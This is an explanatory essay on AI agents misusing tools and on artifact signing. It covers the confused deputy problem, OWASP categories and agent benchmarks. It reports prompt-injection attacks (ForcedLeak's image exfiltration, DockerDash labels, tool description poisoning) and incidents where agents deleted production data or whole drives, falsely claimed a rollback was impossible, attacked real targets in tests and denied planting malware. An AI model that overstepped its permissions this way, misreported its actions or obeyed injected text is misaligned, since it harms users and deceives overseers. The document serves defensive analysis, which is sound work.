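# Tool misuse by AI agents and the promotion of unsigned or unverified artifacts

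## How agents call tools and how software is signed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing until it finishes the task or something stops it. Its actions are tool calls, which can run shell commands, query a database, send mail, pay an invoice or install a software package. Tool misuse is a call, or a chain of calls, that the agent is technically able to make but that falls outside what its user or operator intended. An attacker sometimes causes the misuse, but it often happens without one.

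Software signing is much older than tool calling by agents. It began as a way to give people who install a program cryptographic evidence that its bytes match what the publisher released. The two practices now overlap because agents load components that strangers wrote, and some agents also build and release software.

### One tool call, step by step

A language model by itself produces only text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, reads that text, carries out any tool calls in it and returns the results to the model. For example, a shop might run an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds.

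Before the conversation starts, the harness writes a description of each tool into the model's context, which is the text the model reads every time it produces output. The description has a name, a sentence or two on what the tool is for, and a schema, meaning a list of the arguments with the type of each. A customer then writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the model emits this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
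  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-20417",
    "amount": 480.00,
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

The harness checks the request against the schema. A tool of that name exists, the order number is a string, the amount is a number and the currency is on the allowed list, so the harness calls the shop's payment service. It uses the permissions of the person the agent is working for or, very commonly, those of a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than to any one person. The payment service replies, the harness adds the reply to the context as text, and the model reads it and picks its next action, perhaps an email telling the customer that the money is on its way.

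The lamp cost 48 euros, but the call to refund more than that passed because the harness can fully check a call's form but has no way to check its purpose. A developer could add a rule that looks up the order and refuses any refund above the price paid. That rule would catch this call, but it would still allow a refund of exactly 48 euros for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition. Whether the customer deserves a refund depends on the lamp's condition, which the harness can't check from the JSON.

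Checking calls one at a time can also miss misuse that spans several calls. *Agentic AI* (2025) is a catalogue of threats to agents from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community led by a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. It warns that an agent can chain tools in ways that get around the controls on each one. In its example, an agent fetches sensitive data through one interface and then includes the data in an answer the user can see, and each step is allowed on its own. The catalogue also warns that machine identities such as service accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session, so an overly broad permission can go unreviewed for a long time.

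Tool results arrive in the same context as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Text in a web page or an email that the model wrongly follows as an instruction is called a prompt injection. Tool descriptions can mislead the model in the same way, since they are also text in the context. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* counts descriptions and other metadata among the things that guide an agent's behaviour, and so among the things an attacker would want to rewrite. Unlike a conventional program, whose author decides in advance which function runs when, an agent chooses which tools to call while it is running, and a paragraph of documentation can change that choice.

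### Tools, MCP servers, skills and plugins

A tool is a single operation that the model can request, like the refund above. Some tools are built into the harness. Others come from outside, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and the programs that offer them tools. These programs are called MCP servers, and one server may offer dozens of tools. A server can run on the user's own machine or as a service on someone else's. If it runs on someone else's, the agent's operator has no copy of the code and no direct way to notice when it changes.

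A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it meets a certain kind of task, such as formatting a company's invoices or migrating a database. A skill changes what the agent does with the tools it already has and doesn't have to add any tools. That change is harder for a reviewer to assess than a new function with a name and a schema. A plugin is an installable bundle of skills, tool configurations and scripts, so a single installation can add new instructions, MCP servers and code.

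All of these contain prose that affects behaviour, and a reviewer who reads only the code will miss it. The same problem affects files that people don't usually consider part of the program. The essay *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an ordinary package's README can contain hidden instructions that repurpose an agent's connected tools once a retrieval system feeds the README to the agent. Conventional security scanners rarely check READMEs for such instructions.

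### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem, the confused deputy, decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the directory where it was stored, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

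Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but then someone would have to change the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody else granted the licence.

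Hardy argues that the attack worked because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that licensed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the attack would not be possible.

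The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the authority to issue refunds, and it acts on text from a customer who does not. OWASP applies Hardy's term to agents, giving the example of an attacker who gets an agent with database access to run queries that the attacker could never run directly. The agent is, if anything, more exposed than the compiler was. At Tymshare the user supplied a file name that went into one known slot, whereas any text in an agent's context may affect any argument of any call.

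The confused deputy problem does not cover all tool misuse. If a user with full rights over a folder asks an agent to tidy it and the agent deletes the wrong half, the agent has made an ordinary mistake, and nobody has used it to gain authority they lacked.

### A package on its way from build to production

Suppose the shop's developers maintain the refund tool as a package, version 1.4.2. A build server turns the source code into a file. That file is an artifact, which is anything people store and later run or load, including packages, container images, models, skills, plugins, and configuration files.

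The build server then computes the artifact's digest, a short fingerprint of its bytes. With the common algorithm SHA-256, the digest is 64 hexadecimal characters long whether the file is a single word or a large model, and any change to the file gives an unrelated digest. The digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so for most purposes the digest identifies the file. The developers pin the artifact by recording its digest as the version to use. The version number 1.4.2 is much weaker evidence of what the file contains, because whoever controls the package store may be able to attach that number to other bytes.

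A digest identifies an artifact's bytes but doesn't show who endorsed them. An attacker who can replace the package in the store can probably also replace the digest published next to it. A signature addresses this by requiring a secret key, which the signer uses to produce a value that depends on both the key and the artifact's bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can check the value, but only someone with the secret key can make a new one that passes. A valid signature is therefore evidence that the holder of that key endorsed exactly these bytes, but not that the code is safe or that the signer read it. Someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

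Version 1.4.2 now goes to the test environment, where the customers are fictional and the payment service moves no money. If the tests pass, it goes on to production. Each of these moves is a promotion, which means the artifact passes to a stage with more trust or more reach. Publishing a package from a company's private store to a public registry is also a large promotion. The artifact's bytes should stay the same throughout, but the damage they can do grows with each promotion, so just before a promotion is a good time to check them.

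The promotion gate is the automatic check that allows or refuses the move. In the simplest case, it recomputes the file's digest, compares it with the digest of the file that was tested, and checks the signature against the operator's own list of accepted keys, called the trust root. Comparing the digests catches a common mistake. If someone rebuilds the package between test and production, even from the same source, the new file may differ from the tested one, in which case the test results don't apply to it. A sound gate also refuses the move when the signature is missing or when it cannot reach a service it needs for the check, which engineers call failing closed.

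### OWASP's two categories, and where they meet

On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which it developed with more than 100 contributors. The list includes tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) and agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04).

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, describes ASI02 as an agent using valid tools in harmful ways. In its example, a tool accepts plain-language requests, such as one to clean up old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old. The agent deletes them and then mails the summary, with the affected data, to an outside address, and it has permission for every step. ASI02 also covers misuse without an attacker. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a vendor's account of the entry, lists misalignment, unsafe delegation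 and ambiguous instructions among the causes.

OWASP's definitions of tool misuse are not quite consistent. Its *Agentic AI*, in an edition from the same month, defines tool misuse as something attackers cause, and lists harmful actions that arise without malicious input as a separate entry. Comparing incident counts therefore requires checking which definition each count uses. The wider definition, which covers both cases, is more useful to people who run agents, because deleted records are lost whether or not an attacker was involved.

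ASI04 concerns what the agent loads. Sotiropoulos explains that agents pick up third-party tools, prompt packs, extensions and MCP connections while they run, and trust them without strong verification. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* includes registries and update channels in its one-line summary of the category. OWASP's corresponding entry in *Agentic AI* also covers components that are outdated or vulnerable but not malicious. The main difference from ordinary software supply chains is that agents load these components at runtime. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes this as a shift from artifacts fixed at build time to dependencies that the agent resolves as it works. A team can therefore pin and sign everything in its build and still have an agent that fetches unpinned tool descriptions.

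A bad component can cause misuse directly. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* reports a demonstrated case in which a malicious MCP tool package had commands hidden in its descriptor, and an assistant that invoked the tool sent out data from a private code repository. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI04, the supply chain category, a GitHub tool returns output that an attacker has made to look like workflow guidance, and the agent uses its own valid credentials to carry out GitHub operations nobody asked for. The example would fit equally well under ASI02, the misuse category, because ASI04 describes where the problem entered and ASI02 describes what the agent then did.

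Agents can also publish packages through tool calls, which take a name, a few arguments and a credential like any other call. Suppose a developer tells an agent to get the release out today, the tests keep failing, and the agent publishes the build in its working directory. The call is well formed. If the registry requires only a valid credential, the package becomes public within seconds, without a signature or passing tests. If the agent also had access to the signing key, the package would have a valid signature, and other people's agents could install it and read its descriptions into their own contexts.

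## Recognising tool misuse that no attacker caused

An agent can do serious damage with genuine tools, a reasonable request and no hostile text in its context. The harmful call is usually well formed, so the harness executes it and logs a success. Anyone reviewing the log later will have trouble finding the call because its entry looks like the others.

### Where a call goes wrong

The table sorts these failures by the point where the call went wrong, using the shop's refund agent as the example. The log is the harness's record of each call, its arguments and its result.

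| What went wrong | Example call | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented tool | `refund_order`, which doesn't exist, or `cancel_order` when the customer wanted a refund | An "unknown tool" error for the invented name, an ordinary success for the wrong tool |
| Wrong argument | `issue_refund` with 480.00 for a lamp that cost 48 euros | A success, with an amount that appears nowhere earlier in the run |
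| Right action on the wrong target | `delete_all_orders`, meant for the test database, while connected to production | A success, and the production address if the harness records it |
| Harmless calls that harm in combination | `issue_refund`, then `send_replacement` for the same lamp | Two successes under one order number |
| Runaway repetition | `issue_refund` again after every timeout | The same tool and arguments at short intervals |
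| Action beyond the task's permission | `send_email` when the manager asked for a draft | A success, after an instruction that rules it out |

Some calls fit more than one row. It helps to ask what would have made the call acceptable: a different tool, amount or database, or someone's permission.

An operator who watches only for errors will see calls to invented tools, timeouts and arguments that break the schema, but will miss a 480-euro refund on a 48-euro order, which raises no error. To find it, a reviewer has to search the rest of the run for the source of the number. If the order record gave 48.00 and 480.00 appears nowhere before the refund, the model miscopied the price or made it up. This search will also flag some legitimate values, such as totals the model added up.

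The refund and the replacement are harder to spot because either one alone is a sensible response to a broken lamp. Sorting the log by order number instead of time puts them next to each other. If one agent handles refunds and another handles stock, somebody has to join their logs first.

Retries can make the log misleading. A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time, and the payment service may well have issued the refund. An agent that sends the refund once and retries it four times can pay out 240 euros for the lamp while its log shows five failures. Five timeouts on a stock lookup would only cause a delay.

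To tell that the email should have stayed a draft, the reviewer needs to see the instruction as well as the call. The instruction may have disappeared from the model's context before it made the call. When a context fills up, a harness may replace the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that the summary can silently drop a line such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then continues without it. If the harness logs each compaction and its summary, a reviewer can check whether the model still had the instruction.

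Li and colleagues, who surveyed 40 benchmarks of agent safety, use "tool misuse" narrowly, for cases where the agent's goal is harmless but the model makes an error in turning it into a concrete call. They say the most common error is a wrong argument, such as the wrong recipient for an email. If an agent breaks a constraint in order to reach its goal, they classify that as goal misalignment instead. The distinction is reasonable for research, but a log may not be enough to draw it, because an agent that forgot an instruction and one that overrode it can leave the same `send_email` line.

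It is hard to say how often any of this happens. ToolEmu, a 2024 benchmark by Ruan and colleagues, gave an early estimate. Li and colleagues report that even the safest agent it tested had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time, and that 68.8% of the failures the benchmark identified were valid real-world risks. The models behind those figures are long out of date, so the figures don't show how often agents in use now fail.

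### Replit: a database deleted during a freeze

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with it and posting about it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, he had given the agent a standing instruction, in a file called replit.md, to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", which meant that nothing in the live system was to change. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

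The agent ran `npm run db:push`, which changed the production database. In a JavaScript project, `npm run` starts whatever script the project has defined under the name that follows, so the command doesn't show which database it will change. Fortune (2025) reports that data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies was lost.

The agent had this permission because of how Replit had set up its platform. Preview, testing and production all used one database, as heise online reports, and the agent had direct access to it during development sessions. SaaStr accepts some blame because it had never considered that preview and development would share a database. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context. Lemkin concluded on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database,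 faked data* (2025) reports that he said the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database, but he tried a rollback and recovered the data. He still lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online. It is less clear how much the data mattered commercially. The same article calls the project a demo app that held real data, while SaaStr refers to live business data.

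News reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. That explanation is not evidence of a cause, since the model produced it only when Lemkin questioned it and also made the false statement about the rollback in the same episode. The empty queries are a better clue because a reviewer can confirm them in a log and look at what the agent did next. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim to have deleted a database.

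Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable. He announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Replit's current documentation describes the two databases as separate, which keeps an agent working in development from changing production data by mistake. The separation does not protect the development database, but the planning mode would help a user who wants the agent to leave that alone too.

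### Antigravity: a drive deleted to clear a cache

The second incident began with a much smaller request. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, asked Antigravity, Google's platform for agents that write software, for an app that would sort his photos into folders by rating. According to Windows Central, while he was troubleshooting the app, its server needed a restart, which required deleting its cache first.

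The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) reports that the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` on 27 November 2025. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a directory, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The command would have been a normal way to do what Tassos needed if it had ended with the path of the project's cache folder, but it ended with `d:\` and deleted the whole drive.

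Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking the user, and the agent's access evidently reached well beyond the project folder. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover the files, but he had most of them backed up on another drive, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). Google said it was aware of the report and investigating. Tassos accepted part of the responsibility but thought Google shared it, for building a tool with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. A post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), describes an Antigravity agent wiping a C: drive on 21 July 2026, but nobody appears to have verified it.

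A person asked to approve each command would have had a good chance of stopping this one, because the fault is visible in its last three characters. At Replit, approval might not have stopped the command. `npm run db:push` looks routine, and a user who believed that development had its own database would have had little reason to refuse it. A log or an approval prompt can help in that case only if the harness shows which database the command will reach.

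### Tool hallucination when the tool set changes

Incidents like these don't show how often agents misuse tools, and they leave out the many wrong calls that did no damage. Researchers measure some of those calls as "tool hallucination". *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tool-selection hallucination, in which the agent chooses a tool that is unavailable or wrong for the request, from tool-usage hallucination, in which it chooses the right tool but invents an argument name or supplies a wrong value.

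Several methods already reduce these errors, but their developers tested them with tool definitions that didn't change. Qi and colleagues checked whether the methods still reduce errors when the definitions change. For each of about 1,000 requests, they prepared six tool lists, each with one tool that could do the job. One list kept the original definitions. The others replaced the right tool with an equivalent under a different name, rewrote its description, renamed its arguments, made all three changes at once, or added decoys with similar names. They then tested five existing methods on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, after tuning each method on the original list only.

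These are some of the error rates for Llama, in percent. Gorilla fine-tunes the model on tool documentation, PRISMS adjusts the model's internal activations when a detector fires, and EscapeGuard is the method Qi and colleagues propose.

| Method | Original tools | Same function, new name | Average over six lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 50.4 | 41.4 |
| Gorilla | 13.2 | 58.9 | 43.4 |
| PRISMS | 15.8 | 53.3 | 41.7 |
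| EscapeGuard | 7.4 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

(The averages count argument errors as well for the lists with renamed arguments.)

Changing only the name more than doubles the untreated model's errors. All five older methods help on the tools they were tuned for, but they leave the average slightly worse than no treatment, by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points across the two models. The paper also compares a fall of 7.5 points on the original list with a rise of 13.0 points elsewhere. This comparison overstates the harm because the 13.0 is the sum of the changes over five lists. A fairer reading is that the losses elsewhere cancel out the gains on the original list.

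Qi and colleagues trace this to the models' existing preferences for certain tool names. They removed the tool list, sampled ten answers to each request, and counted how often the most frequent tool name appeared. A name that appeared in seven of the ten answers would give a score of 0.7, and the averages for six models ranged from 0.61 to 0.78. Errors stayed low when the real tool list matched the preferred name, however strong the preference, but rose with the strength of the preference when the list conflicted with it. The five older methods strengthened these preferences, which fits their good results on familiar tools and bad results on renamed ones.

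EscapeGuard works while the model is running and needs no retraining. A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the model's preference conflicts with the current tool list. If the estimate passes a threshold, EscapeGuard increases the model's attention to the names and descriptions on the list, and then to the schema of the tool the model chooses. Its gains held for both models when the tool sets were changed. They were smallest against decoys, where Llama's error rate fell from 38.0% to 24.4%.

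The method reduced the rate of wrong argument values by less than one percentage point in the models for which the paper reports the change. The 480-euro refund is an error of this kind. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model through an interface can't add it. The tests used single requests and open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't establish how often a current frontier model makes these errors. Larger models made fewer errors. On one benchmark, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version chose the wrong tool in 10.6% of cases without any treatment, compared with 18.4% for the 8-billion version.

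When an agent uses someone else's MCP server, the provider can cause a burst of wrong calls just by renaming a tool. The burst would start on the day of the change, and if the model keeps calling the tool by its old name, the log would show many "unknown tool" errors.

### Recovering after a call fails

An agent's response to an error matters as much as the error itself, as the repeated refunds show. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tests this response with 6,800 tasks, of which 1,000 form the public test set, in four simulated settings: database records, information retrieval, files and scheduling. The simulator introduces faults during a task by changing a tool's schema, imposing a rate limit, letting a call time out, refusing authorisation or returning a confusing error message. Each fault follows a fixed plan, so two agents can face the same failure and a developer can replay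 it after changing the agent.

Every task also has a limit on steps, tool calls and retries. Sigdel and Baral report the share of tasks that an agent completes within 4, 8, 16 and 32 calls. An agent that succeeds only by calling a tool over and over will score badly at the low limits.

The experiment used three simple rule-based programs and no language model. The first followed fixed rules, the second also repaired common argument errors by consulting the schema, and the third added a light policy check. All three completed 25% of the tasks. The two programs with repair recovered from about half of the timeouts and half of the schema changes, while the first recovered from none. Yet they completed hardly any more timeout tasks (50.2% against 49.9%) and slightly fewer schema-change tasks. Raising the limit on calls made no difference, and repair led to more policy violations when schemas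 had changed.

All three scored zero on the tasks with authorisation faults and the tasks with rate limits. I would read the authorisation result with caution, because a task counts as a success only if the agent meets all its criteria. An agent that is refused, stops and reports back would fail the task, although many operators would want it to do that.

So the paper supplies a test bench, and its 25% should not be quoted as a failure rate for AI agents. The title is also somewhat broader than the tasks, since most of the faults are operational problems that any program has with an unreliable service. A good score would be weak evidence that an agent respects a code freeze. We also can't assume that a good score on some other safety test would carry over. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks, they found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models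 alike (an agreement score of 0.10, where 1 is complete agreement).

### Out-of-scope action by 2026 models

The agents in these benchmarks fail at their tasks, but more capable agents have also gone outside a task's limits to complete it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed such a case in August 2026. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. The agents were supposed to attack a cyber range, a controlled network that imitates a real one. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet instead. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

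The test conditions were very different from those of an office assistant. AISI had given the agents live internet access to let them fetch their own tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also disabled the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do without them. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the set-up as "under deliberately permissive conditions". The 122 runs cover all seven models, so 10 in 122 isn't the rate for any one of them.

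In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in keywords and domain records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). It created fake GitHub accounts, submitted a bug fix containing hidden malware, and used a second account to vouch for the code. When another user called the submission malicious, the agent denied it and swapped in a new version of the malware. The developer refused the code. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet service providers of various kinds and put a malicious server online, though the attack could not have worked on the port it used.

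A reviewer checking each call separately would have seen properly formed account registrations, code submissions and emails. AISI's security team noticed the incident because the test system was connecting through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within about an hour and has found no resulting real-world harm.

It is still unclear how far the Mythos 5 agent understood what it was doing. iTnews reports that, in reasoning published by AISI, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real but seems to have concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise. According to Help Net Security, AISI is not certain when the agent realised that its actions had left the test. The institute has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future ones.

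### Whether "misuse" is the right word

Misuse means a tool call outside what the user or operator intended, and logs don't record intent. This hardly matters for the two deletions, because Lemkin had put the freeze in writing and nobody could read a request to clear a cache as permission to erase a drive.

Other cases are less clear. Suppose a manager tells the shop's agent to cancel the Martin order, and two customers called Martin have open orders. The agent cancels the older one, but the manager meant the newer. This is misuse by the definition, but a new employee might have made the same mistake, and it was partly caused by the ambiguous instruction.

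The log does show that a search returned two orders and that the agent cancelled one without asking. Li and colleagues list irreversible actions without confirmation as a separate form of tool misuse, and I think that description fits better here. The agent's mistake was that it didn't ask, and a reviewer can establish this without knowing which Martin the manager meant. If the shop could restore a cancelled order with one click, guessing would have been reasonable and "misuse" would be too strong a word.

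Sometimes the instruction is clear but false. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access anyway. The models assumed that the systems they could reach were part of the exercise, which was reasonable given what they had been told. It would be odd to describe their first tool calls as misuse by the agent, since the people running the test had supplied both the false statement and the open connection.

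When signs appeared that the targets were real, the three models acted differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached production systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The false prompt can't explain why two of them continued. In a log of such a run, the calls to judge are those that follow the first tool result contradicting the instructions.

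## Recognising tool misuse that an attacker caused

When an attacker has steered the agent, the odd value often appears earlier in the run, in text that somebody outside the company wrote. For example, the address that received the shop's customer list might be at the bottom of an email the agent read two calls before. If the model simply miscopied a price, the wrong number usually appears nowhere earlier. To tell an attack from a mistake, a reviewer has to read what the tools returned as well as what the agent sent, so the harness needs to log both in full.

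An attacker can cause tool misuse without a password. Sasi Levi, who leads research at Noma Security, told CTech that attackers sometimes "only need influence over something your trusted agent will consume". That can be a web page, an email, a tool's description, or the output of a tool that has worked well so far.

### Instructions in what a tool returns

Suppose a user asks an agent to check an inbox. The agent's mail tool correctly returns the messages, but one contains instructions that an attacker wrote for the agent. If the agent follows them, an indirect prompt injection has succeeded. It is indirect because the attacker reached the agent through material it was reading. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the agent.

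Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant malicious instructions in material that an agent would read. The competition covered 41 scenarios and 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and text in a marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary still looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

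The participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least some of the time. An agent's own account of a run is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong. The record of tool calls is better evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that it is often too long and complex for a person to inspect effectively.

Searching the record for out-of-place tools wouldn't have helped much either, because the organisers chose harmful actions that fitted the agent's task. Marking emails as read is a normal part of sorting an inbox. A more useful method is to find the first call that the user's request doesn't explain, then read the tool results just before it.

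### ForcedLeak: customer data sent out through an image

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. In July 2025 Noma reported a flaw in it, named ForcedLeak, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Noma's report at length. Noma demonstrated data theft through the flaw in research. Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had used the flaw against a real customer, according to an article from The Register reproduced by updategamers (2025).

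The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a contact form on a company's website and saves each entry as a sales lead. The name, company and email fields were too short for a set of instructions, so Noma put its text in the description field, which accepted 42,000 characters. According to Willison in *ForcedLeak*, the text contained ordinary questions, a request for the email addresses of the company's leads, and a request to end the answer with an image whose web address included those email addresses.

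The stolen data left in the request for the image. To display an image, a browser has to request it from the server named in the image's address, and whoever runs that server can read the whole address. The theft works even if the server has no image to send back.

The table follows the chain through a system that checks each step separately.

| Step | What a check on this step sees | Why the step passes |
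|---|---|---|
| An outsider submits the form | A new lead with a long description | The form exists to collect text from strangers |
| An employee asks the agent about the lead | A routine request from an authorised user | The employee is doing their job |
| The agent reads the lead | A read of the record the employee asked about | The task requires it |
| The agent looks up other leads' email addresses | A read from the customer database | The agent has permission to read leads |
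| The agent writes its answer | Text with an image in it | Answers may contain images |
| The employee's screen loads the image | A request to a domain on the approved list | The domain really is on the list |

Salesforce had anticipated something like the last step and let its pages load content only from domains on an approved list. But one of those domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as five dollars. The check, working as designed, would still allow content from that domain after someone else bought it.

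Willison calls the case a classic "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. Each of these abilities is normal for a sales agent. The harm comes from combining all three in one run, which a check can detect only if it tracks what the agent has already read. A reviewer can notice the problem most easily in the fourth row, where the agent collected the addresses of other leads after the employee had asked about one.

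An auditor who checks only who ran the query would wrongly suspect the employee, who did nothing unusual. The outsider never logged in, so to detect them the auditor has to read the lead's description, where a question about mixing colours would have looked odd in a sales record. Noma advised Salesforce's customers to search their existing leads for this kind of text.

Salesforce Ben reports that Salesforce secured the expired domain again and, on 8 September 2025, began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. In its alert, Salesforce described the list as protection for when an injection has already succeeded. These changes limit where the agents can send data, but they do not make the agents less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text.

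Most of the details come from Noma, which sells security products for agents and has an interest in alarming findings, but the patch and Salesforce's alert support the main account. Salesforce isn't the only company with the problem. Itay Ravia, head of another security team, Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a data-theft flaw his team had found at Microsoft.

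### DockerDash: instructions in a container image

Noma also found a flaw in Ask Gordon, the AI assistant from Docker, whose software packages programs as container images. An image can carry labels, which are short notes written by its author. According to Levi, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), Gordon read a malicious label and forwarded its instruction to the MCP Gateway, the component that connects Gordon to its tools. The gateway then used those tools to carry out the instruction. No step checked whether the instruction had come from the user.

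ForcedLeak could only steal data, but the damage from DockerDash depended on where Gordon was running. Blueinfy's *DockerDash* (2026) explains that an attacker could run arbitrary commands if the victim used Gordon from the command line or in the cloud. In the desktop version, Gordon had only read-only tools for inspecting the system, but the attacker could still use them to steal data. A read-only permission stops an agent from changing what it reads, but the agent can still put that data into an answer or a web address.

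Docker fixed the flaw in version 4.50.0, released in November 2025. According to TechNadu's *DockerDash Ask Gordon AI Vulnerability Exposes Supply Chain Risks*, the fix added a user confirmation step and blocked images from user-supplied URLs. The second change closes the same kind of route for leaking data that Salesforce closed.

The label is part of the image, so the image's digest and any signature over that digest cover it. If the attacker had published and signed the image, the signature would have been valid.

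### Instructions in a tool's own description

In tool description poisoning, a malicious provider hides instructions in a tool's description. The user may never see them, because many programs show only the tool's name. According to Docker's guidance on the risks of MCP, a provider can also wait until the user has approved the tool and then change its description.

A poisoned description can also affect tools from other providers, which Docker calls shadowing. Suppose the shop installs a currency converter from an outside MCP server. The converter's description could contain a sentence about how to use `issue_refund`, and the agent might follow it the next time a customer complains. The log would then show a strange refund but no call to the converter, because the description influenced the agent just by being in its context.

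To let people investigate tool misuse that an attacker may have caused, the harness has to record both the calls and the tool descriptions as the model received them that day. Recording a digest of each description makes later changes easy to notice, but someone still has to read the new text and judge it.

### Descriptions written to win selection

A provider can also profit by influencing which tool an agent chooses. If two tools can both track a parcel, the model picks one by reading their names and descriptions. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that this metadata can shape the model's preferences and redirect its calls before any tool returns a result. A dishonest provider could describe its tracker as the official one and collect the name and address of every customer whose parcel the agent looks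 up.

Qi and colleagues measured models' preferences for certain tool names. An attacker could also exploit these preferences by giving a malicious tool the name the model expects, and the name alone may be enough to make the model choose it.

A reviewer can't easily tell from the text alone whether a flattering tool description is an attack, because honest companies also write that their products are accurate and easy to use. That depends on what the tool does with the calls it receives. The reviewer can at least see in the log when calls shifted from one tool to another. If nearly all parcel lookups went to one tool until Tuesday and to another from Wednesday, and somebody installed a new server on Tuesday evening, the reviewer knows to read the new tool's description.

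### False feedback from a tool already chosen

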